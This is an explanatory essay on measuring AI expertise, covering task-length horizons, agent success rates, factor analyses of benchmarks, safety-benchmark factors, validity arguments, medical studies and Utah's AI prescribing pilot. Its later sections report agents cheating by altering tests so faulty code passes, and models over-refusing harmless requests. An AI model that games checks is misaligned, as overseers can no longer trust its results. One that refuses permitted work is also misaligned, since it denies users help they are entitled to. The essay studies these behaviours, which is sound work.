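*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure relies heavily on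 people's guesses about how long the work would take.

The models did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

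Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design could come close to METR's standard and still not be worth using. A useful comparison would be how many human researchers' designs the same staff would reject, because most first drafts of an evaluation probably need a lot of work.

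In an earlier evaluation, from June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's tests. On an open-ended research task, however, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

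METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.)

### Work that nobody designed as a test

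OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

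| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kinds of task changed over these months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied greatly by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

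These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If the two groups of October tasks are treated as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, a curve of METR's type through both results crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, or roughly one eighteenth of a working week. The curve is fitted to only two points, and OpenAI's researchers use a mixture of models, but uncertainty in the method is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

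The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal reports Naam's company figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The curve through OpenAI's October results also crosses 80% at about 16 minutes. But Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capabilities index, not from METR's own tests of those models.

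The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks researchers delegate cannot be done, because a file is missing or the idea is wrong, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80% of tasks of any length. A human colleague would fail at those tasks too, so a fair comparison with experts would need to include how often researchers complete the same tasks themselves, which nobody has reported.

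FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes written by AI on whether the people who maintain a project would accept them, a standard used in ordinary software work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A program can pass a test and still be hard to read or fit badly with the rest of the project, so a maintainer's standard includes some of the judgment that automatic scoring misses.

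With supervision, AI systems have completed much larger projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, which would take more than 13 hours to read at a line per second, so Sumner can't have checked the work mainly by reading it. A translation is easier to check than most projects of its size, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. It also requires much less planning, because someone has already decided what to build. The project is strong evidence that an expert with Claude can do in days what would normally take a team months, but weaker evidence that Claude could have done it without the expert.

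Two benchmarks of paid work outside AI research gave very different results when they appeared in autumn 2025. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average. In blind comparisons, other professionals rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

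Much stronger models have appeared since, so neither percentage describes today's systems. But the contrast shows how much the results depend on the choice of work. In GDPval, the model received precise instructions and usually had to produce a document, which language models do well. The freelance projects were typically longer and often required video, drawings or three-dimensional models. Common failures included damaged or incomplete files.

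| Work | Who set it | Who judged the result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research tasks | Its own researchers | OpenAI, which estimated the success rates | None after the task was handed over |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Cognition, by the standard of a project's maintainers | None during the task |
| Translation of Bun | Sumner | Sumner, with the old program to compare against | Supervision throughout |
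| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Other professionals, without knowing the source | Detailed instructions and files |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers, from projects they had done | Human evaluators, from a client's point of view | The client's brief and files |

### Missing judgment or missing feedback

One explanation for the gap between METR's software tasks and everyday work is that models lack judgment. They can carry out a plan, but are worse at deciding what matters, which result to trust and when the work is good enough. METR's observations of Mythos 5 fit this explanation, as does The Rundown AI's account of interviews for OpenAI's study. It reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless AI output.

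Another explanation is that models do worse at work that is hard to check, because developers have trouble training them for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can do this easily when a program marks the attempts, but not when experts have to read every result or when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was worthwhile. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and warned that other work may not have seen the same speed-up.

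The explanations are compatible, since a lack of feedback could explain the models' poor judgment, as it often does for human professionals. But some people learn to choose good research questions over a career of only a few dozen projects. If models need thousands of marked attempts to learn the same thing, they lack a way of learning from scarce feedback, and a better marking program would solve the problem only in fields that have one.

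OpenAI's results by kind of task fit neither explanation well. The agents usually failed at inference code, even though software can test it for correctness and speed, and usually succeeded at monitoring training runs, even though that involves noticing when something looks wrong. Inference code may be difficult because it has to work with a large private system that the model has never seen, and monitoring may be easy because one training run resembles another. If so, the agents lack knowledge of a particular workplace, which new employees also lack at first but pick up over several months.

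The progress on evaluation design is evidence against a fixed limit on models' judgment. Models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline in about a year, even though no program can grade such designs. OpenAI researchers have seen a similar change. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. It is too early to estimate how fast judgment is improving, because METR has few tests of this kind and its researcher Matt Putz says that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

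Researchers could test the explanations with finished projects whose outcomes they have not published. They would show a model the first week's notes from each project, ask which projects to continue, and grade its choices against the outcomes. A developer could train a model this way on half of the projects and test it on the rest. If the training also improved the model's choices in other fields, a lack of feedback would be the better explanation. If it helped only with projects like those in the training set, models would need separate training for each kind of work, and an employer could not assume that good judgment on one kind of project extended to another.

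## Whether the traits rise and fall together across models

An exam score could still be a useful sign of the other traits if models that score higher on exams also tend to be better calibrated, steadier and quicker to catch mistakes. An employer could then pick the model with the highest score and expect it to do well on the other traits, without knowing why they go together. To check whether they do, researchers have to measure all of these traits in many models. They have done this on a large scale for exams, but rarely for anything else.

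### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. Suppose researchers have given a large group of models three exams, and have also scored each model on calibration and on how consistently it answers repeated questions. These figures are invented:

| | Law | Chemistry | Mathematics | Calibration | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
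| Chemistry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Calibration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Consistency | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. The researchers now ask whether a few hidden quantities, called factors, could have produced the table. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with a factor. If a single factor is behind all the correlations, then

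correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

Loadings of 0.89 fit the three exams perfectly, because 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, so this factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in exam scores. A factor that accounts for much of the variation in many tests is a general factor.

The same factor cannot explain the rest of the table. Calibration and consistency would each need a loading of about 0.77 to produce their correlation of 0.6. Law has a loading of 0.89, so it would then correlate with calibration at 0.89 × 0.77 ≈ 0.69, but the correlation in the table is 0.1. The researchers need a second factor that is only weakly related to the first.

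Factor analysis can reveal only what the chosen tests measure. Someone who analyzed only the three exams would have found one strong factor and might have concluded that models differ mainly in one general ability.

A factor is also only a summary and may not correspond to a real cause. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman discovered the positive manifold in people, meaning that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on these tests. According to Krakauer, psychologists still disagree about whether this pattern comes from a single capacity or from different tests drawing on overlapping skills.

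### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, from summarising news articles to solving mathematics problems. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers had expected with so few models. The models date from the time of GPT-3, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

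In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a single general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, it accounted for about 66% of the variation, and Ilić and Gignac described it as a measure of achievement rather than intelligence.

Studies from 2026 mostly find that one factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, that factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. One factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, although as many as three factors were stronger than chance would produce.

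Krumdick and colleagues also used their factors to predict the performance of models they had set aside. They gave each of these models only 16 well-chosen questions, then predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks for which they had not seen its answers. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

Even in specialised subjects, models that do well in one tend to do well in others. A person who knows the pitch accents of Japanese words is not especially likely to know organic chemistry, but a model trained on text from every field can often answer questions on both. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In each of the four subjects with the most questions, models' estimated ability correlated with their estimated overall ability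 at between 0.81 and 0.87. These figures are a little high because the overall estimate includes the subject itself.

Krakauer found one pair of benchmarks with almost no correlation (0.04): HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU. This is weak evidence that knowledge exams reveal little about a model's programming ability, because Krakauer had scores on both benchmarks for only a small number of models, apparently nine or a few more. With nine models, a correlation of 0.04 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69. The correlation may also be low because the models' HumanEval scores varied little. MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024, when most of the models that took it could probably already solve short programming problems.

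Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill for another beneath the general factor. After he had subtracted the factor from the scores on five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. However, arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same result. The factor is close to a plain average of the five scores, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to about zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of

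−1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25

A model that scores above its own average on one benchmark must score below it on at least one other, whether or not its developers sacrificed one ability to improve another.

### Correlating accuracy with accuracy

Nearly all of these studies compare accuracy on one set of questions with accuracy on another. They are good evidence that a model with a high score on one exam will do well on another, which supports the modest claim about knowledge and reasoning. They do not test whether the same model is well calibrated, asks for missing information or keeps a project on course.

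Krumdick and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right, not how confident the model was, and most of their tasks were short. They warn that long tasks may require abilities their data do not represent. Sharma and colleagues asked every model to state its confidence with each answer, but their factor analysis used only whether the answers were right. Their data could therefore support at least a first test of whether more accurate models are also better calibrated.

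Tests that differ more from exams have given mixed results. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for a hidden token without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. One part, completing patterns in pictures, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence of a separate ability.

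*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covered far more models, over 4,000 from a public leaderboard of freely downloadable ones. One of its six benchmarks measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, which is closer to a working habit than to knowledge. With the general factor separated out, a model's remaining skill at following instructions was only weakly related to its size but strongly related to how its developers had trained it after the initial training on text. Some of the same training choices were associated with lower scores on a reasoning benchmark. A habit that depends on such choices is hard to predict from general ability.

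Few studies directly correlate exam-like skill with another expert trait. In BrokenMath, models that solved more problems accepted fewer false statements, but with only ten models, the true correlation could be as strong as −0.9 or close to zero.

### Three factors in safety benchmarks

Researchers have applied the same methods to how models behave when they receive harmful, harmless or misleading requests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks, and used the 134 models with complete data for their factor analysis. One factor accounted for only 47% of the variation. Three accounted for 77%:

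- Refusal strictness: how readily a model refuses requests, including harmless ones that look harmful.
- Truthfulness: mainly whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods.
- Contextual harm: how a model handles certain harmful requests, including health questions.

Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a model that refuses to help a burglar may be no more or less likely than others to repeat a myth. Refusal strictness did correlate with contextual harm, at 0.65.

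Within the first factor, models that scored well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An average of the three scores would hide this trade-off, and a developer could raise the average by making a model refuse almost everything.

The division into exactly three factors is less certain because it matches how the researchers marked the answers. They used language models to mark the four benchmarks behind refusal strictness, a search for set phrases to mark the two behind contextual harm, and two other kinds of program to mark the remaining pair. Benchmarks marked in similar ways may agree partly because their markers make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes would not easily explain why models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, so the evidence for that trade-off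 is stronger. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names for the factors are summaries, not established traits.

The study included no tests of knowledge or skill, so it cannot show whether a high exam score goes with any of the three. In Burnell and colleagues' older data, TruthfulQA, the main benchmark behind the truthfulness factor, had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, alongside school mathematics. Truthfulness of this kind may therefore go together with exam skill, while refusal strictness may not. Confirming this would require scores for the same models on both kinds of test.

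### Common size and common ancestry

Even a table with all the right columns could mislead, partly because models differ enormously in size. Larger models, those with more parameters, usually do better at nearly everything, so two abilities can correlate across models just because both improve with size. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that, for this reason, the capabilities researchers extract from benchmarks are often little more than proxies for size. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that their general factor was closely tied to the number of parameters.

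Burnell and colleagues published enough figures to estimate how much size matters. If two abilities correlate with size at a and b, size alone would make them correlate at a × b. If their actual correlation is r, the correlation among models of equal size is

(r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Comprehension correlated with size (on a logarithmic scale) at 0.70, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.49. This gives:

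| Pair of abilities | Correlation across 29 models | Expected from size alone | Estimate at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

Most of the connection between these abilities disappears after controlling for model size, and with 29 models, what remains could be chance. The correlation is still useful for choosing between a small model and a large one, but much less so for choosing between two large ones, the usual choice for an employer who wants an expert. Researchers can't easily repeat the calculation for current models because many companies keep sizes secret. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of 39 models.

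Models are also often copies of one another or otherwise related. Of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, 21 came from three companies, and several were the same model in different sizes. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are modified, merged or compressed versions of a small number of originals. Counting each as a separate test-taker wrongly treats their results as independent.

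Statisticians have a rough correction. If n models fall into families of m members, and members of a family resemble each other with a correlation of c, the sample carries about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent models. Take 4,000 models in families of 100, with a resemblance of 0.8 (both figures are invented). They are worth about 4,000 ÷ 80.2 ≈ 50 independent ones. A correlation that looks extremely precise with 4,000 models may therefore be quite uncertain.

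Adding questions does not solve this problem. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that benchmarks can be very long because models never tire, but that the statistical methods need many test-takers. Krumdick and colleagues avoided public leaderboards, partly because of the copies on them, and drew their 65 models from 26 organisations. Their sample is better than many larger ones, but still small by the standards of human testing.

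### Selection and the passage of time

Developers' choices about which models to release can create or hide correlations. Suppose that exam skill and reliability are unrelated among all the models that developers train, and that both follow a bell curve. A developer releases a model only if the sum of its two scores is above average. Among the released models, the two traits correlate at about −0.47, because models poor at both are never released and any released model with a low exam score must be reliable enough to make up for it.

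If companies instead release only models that pass a minimum standard on both traits, the narrower range of models will make a real connection between the traits look weaker, as it does among licensed doctors. Outsiders seldom know which rule a company followed or how many models it discarded.

Time is probably the most serious confounder, because nearly everything about models has improved together over time. The next example has four invented models from each of three years. Each pair gives a model's exam score, then its consistency score.

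| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35, 45 | 35, 55 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 |
| 2025 | 55, 60 | 55, 70 | 65, 60 | 65, 70 |
| 2026 | 75, 75 | 75, 85 | 85, 75 | 85, 85 |

Within each year the correlation is exactly zero. In 2026, for example, the two models with 85 in the exam have consistency scores of 75 and 85, and so do the two with 75. But both averages rise every year, the exam average from 40 to 60 to 80 and the consistency average from 50 to 65 to 80. Across all 12 models, the variance of the exam scores is 292, that of the consistency scores is 175, and their covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) is 200. The correlation is therefore

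200 ÷ √(292 × 175) ≈ 0.88

When the three years are pooled, exam scores predict consistency very well, because later models are better at both. Among the 2026 models alone, exam scores don't predict consistency, so they wouldn't help a buyer find the most consistent of those models.

Krakauer checked for this effect among exams. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. After Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend, the general factor's share across 19 models fell from 90% to 77%, and the remaining correlations averaged 0.71. Exam-like skills therefore seem to go together even among models of similar age. Neither Krakauer nor the other factor studies applied this check to the link between exam scores and the rest of the bundle. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested became steadily more accurate over two years while their reliability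 hardly improved, which is some reason to expect a different result there.

### Comparing current models

Until someone builds a table with all the traits, the alternative is to compare a few leading models on whatever measurements exist. One of the newest concerns cheating, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes it. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

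| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If everyday work prompted dishonesty as often as these scenarios do, someone who delegated 1,000 tasks could expect about 8 dishonest results from Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google developed both the third and the last model in the table, so a company's name is a poor guide to a model's honesty. The gap between those two might reflect general ability, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation and belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models. Model size, time of development and deliberate training against cheating could each explain the gap.

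GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also appear together in several earlier tests:

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank on expert questions (HLE-Diamond, November) | Second | First |
| Groups of easy questions answered correctly every time | 92.4% | 73.7% |
| Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Attempts completed with a simulated robot | 61% | 43% |

Fable did better than the other model on the expert exam but worse on the other three. Someone choosing between the two by exam score would have picked Fable, which cheated about five times as often.

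Astra does not lead on everything outside exams either. When it did not know a fact, it guessed far more often than Gemini 4 Carbon did. Yet it almost never cheats when working as an agent, so admitting ignorance appears to be a separate habit from not cheating. Similarly, on the safety benchmarks, behaviours that people might all call "safe" split into several factors.

These comparisons include too few models to establish how the traits are related across models. With two models, any two traits on which they differ correlate perfectly, at either 1 or −1, because a straight line always passes through two points. With five, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 before researchers would usually rule out chance. They would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Only a few companies build models at the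 level of Astra and Fable. Adding those companies' older and smaller models would enlarge the sample but bring back the effects of time, size and common ancestry.

A handful of models is more useful for testing the strong claim, because a single exception would refute it. Astra is a good candidate for an exception, since it came second on some of the hardest exam questions in use but guessed more than half the time when it did not know a fact. Human specialists might guess just as often on the same questions, though. Checking this would require giving them the same test, with the same freedom to say that they do not know.

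## What evidence would justify calling a model an expert

Calling a model an expert implies that it has a whole set of traits, and a test of guessing covers only one of them. Testing specialists have a method for working out what evidence such a claim needs.

### Validation as an argument

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that all evidence about validity concerns how people interpret and use scores, according to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025). Michael Kane later turned this idea into a procedure for stating the claim, listing every inference that leads from the score to the claim, and finding evidence for each.

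If a hospital reads that a model got 90% on a medical licensing exam and decides to let it advise patients, it makes four inferences:

- Scoring: the 90% correctly records how well the model answered. This fails if the official answers are wrong. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that about 8.8% of the questions in a popular school mathematics benchmark have errors. Removing them moved one model from ninth place to second out of 11.
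- Generalisation: the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. New and reworded questions can test this.
- Extrapolation: a model that answers such questions well will also advise patients well. Only results with patients can show this directly.
- Decision: advice of that quality is worth the risk. This depends on how much harm the mistakes do and on what the patients would do otherwise.

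Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another. A perfect answer key, for example, helps score the exam accurately but is not evidence of how well the model would perform with patients. The dispute over the word "expert" is mostly about extrapolation, the inference from exam scores to performance in real work.

### Two claims from one score

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) compares two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The first is that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the second is that it has reached "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning". The first claim goes only slightly beyond the evidence, because the two kinds of problem use some of the same techniques. The second also covers common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own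 thinking, and olympiad scores provide little evidence about these.

Accuracy on a textbook is something researchers can measure directly, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, so researchers can only infer it. They list five things to check:

- Content: whether the test covers the subject.
- External validity: whether the result holds in other settings.
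- Criterion validity: whether the score predicts an outcome that matters.
- Construct validity: whether the test measures the intended ability and not, say, memory.
- Consequences: whether using the score in this way does good or harm.

A claim about a construct, such as reasoning ability, needs evidence on all five kinds of validity. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anyone claiming that a high scorer can answer other graduate-level questions should check whether GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams. To claim general reasoning ability, they would also have to show that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't merely reflect specialised knowledge.

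"Expert" is a construct too, but a hospital can often avoid defining expertise. If it only wants to know whether a model refers the right patients to specialists, it can measure that. In mathematics, direct evidence already exists. The proofs of open conjectures in 2026 support a claim of expert-level problem-solving far better than any olympiad score could, because proving open conjectures is part of what expert mathematicians do.

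### What benchmark designers leave out

Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth did not define what they were meant to measure, and 47.8% of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and 32.4% included a human baseline. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

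The review also explains how reusing human exams can mislead. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. The review covers papers up to 2024. Many of its categories required judgement, and when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

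### Exam questions and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested the extrapolation step in medicine. They took the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, to each question in MedQA, a benchmark made from US medical licensing questions. For each answer, they searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten patients whose doctors had recorded it in the assessment and plan. This gave each exam question ten real cases that called for the same knowledge.

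The first three columns of figures in the table are theirs. The last follows from them, if all three cover the same cases:

accuracy after a wrong exam answer = (accuracy on all cases − exam accuracy × accuracy after a right exam answer) ÷ (1 − exam accuracy)

| Model | Exam | All hospital cases | Cases whose exam question it got right | Cases whose exam question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
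| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on the exam. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right exam answer is a poor predictor of performance on real cases, because accuracy after a right answer was not much higher than accuracy overall. But the overall figure includes the cases where the model had answered the exam question correctly. When accuracy after a right answer is compared with accuracy after a wrong one (last column), the exam answers were quite informative for most of the models. PMY MedLlama was five times as likely to get a case right if it had answered the matching exam question correctly than if it had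 answered it incorrectly. GPT-4's exam answers were almost no help in predicting which cases it would get right.

Exam scores did not help to choose between models. Across the seven models, exam accuracy and accuracy on hospital cases correlate at about −0.06, although with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which lowered its score but may have had nothing to do with its medical knowledge. All seven models are long out of date, so the study's method is more useful than its results. A hospital could repeat the study with current models and publish the results without sharing patient records.

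### When patients do the asking

Doctors wrote the hospital notes, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested what happens when the information comes from ordinary people. This randomised study, led by Andrew Bean, who also led the benchmark review, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

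The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without the models did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups of people did about equally well at deciding what to do.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick the right condition from those the model had mentioned. The models' scores on licensing exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, were also a poor predictor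 of how well people did.

A good doctor gets patients to mention what they left out, as the tired man's doctor did by asking about the stairs. But nobody in the study consulted a doctor through the same chat window, so the study doesn't show how much better a human expert would have done.

Users who know some medicine may get more from a model. In a 2026 trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through patient cases. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Models newer than the three in Bean's study may also ask better questions, but their exam scores cannot show whether they do.

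Unlike Bean's study, *MentalHospital* (2026) compared models with clinicians, though the psychiatric patients were simulated. It gave the same consultations to 12 models, eight experts and 14 trainees. On objective measures, the trainees scored 27 percentage points higher than the best specialised medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. But in ratings of the consultations, the best models were rated higher than the experts on diagnostic rigour, choice of treatment and expressed empathy, and lower on interviewing. A single verdict on whether models match psychiatrists would hide these differences.

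### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults who had not seen a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on its launch. The pilot collects evidence about the system's work in three stages, each with less supervision:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient.
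2. Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions every day afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients, which may mean 500 in addition to those in the first stage. The system can choose only from approved treatments for the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027.

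A little arithmetic shows how much each stage can establish. If a physician finds no serious error among n patients, the true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about

3 ÷ n

or 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. An error that harms one patient in 2,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing at all among the first 500. For a mild cream that may be good enough, but for a drug that can kill it would not be.

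Nolla Health says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often two clinicians agree with each other, and whether the clinicians reached their own decisions before seeing the system's recommendations. Agreement also doesn't show that patients' skin improved. The pilot's published plan has no comparison group, so the pilot can more easily show that the system is acceptably safe than that it is as good as a dermatologist.

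The state makes no such claim. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for the company for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, shows that even evidence gathered in stages may not persuade doctors. A physician had to check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and then about 10% of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

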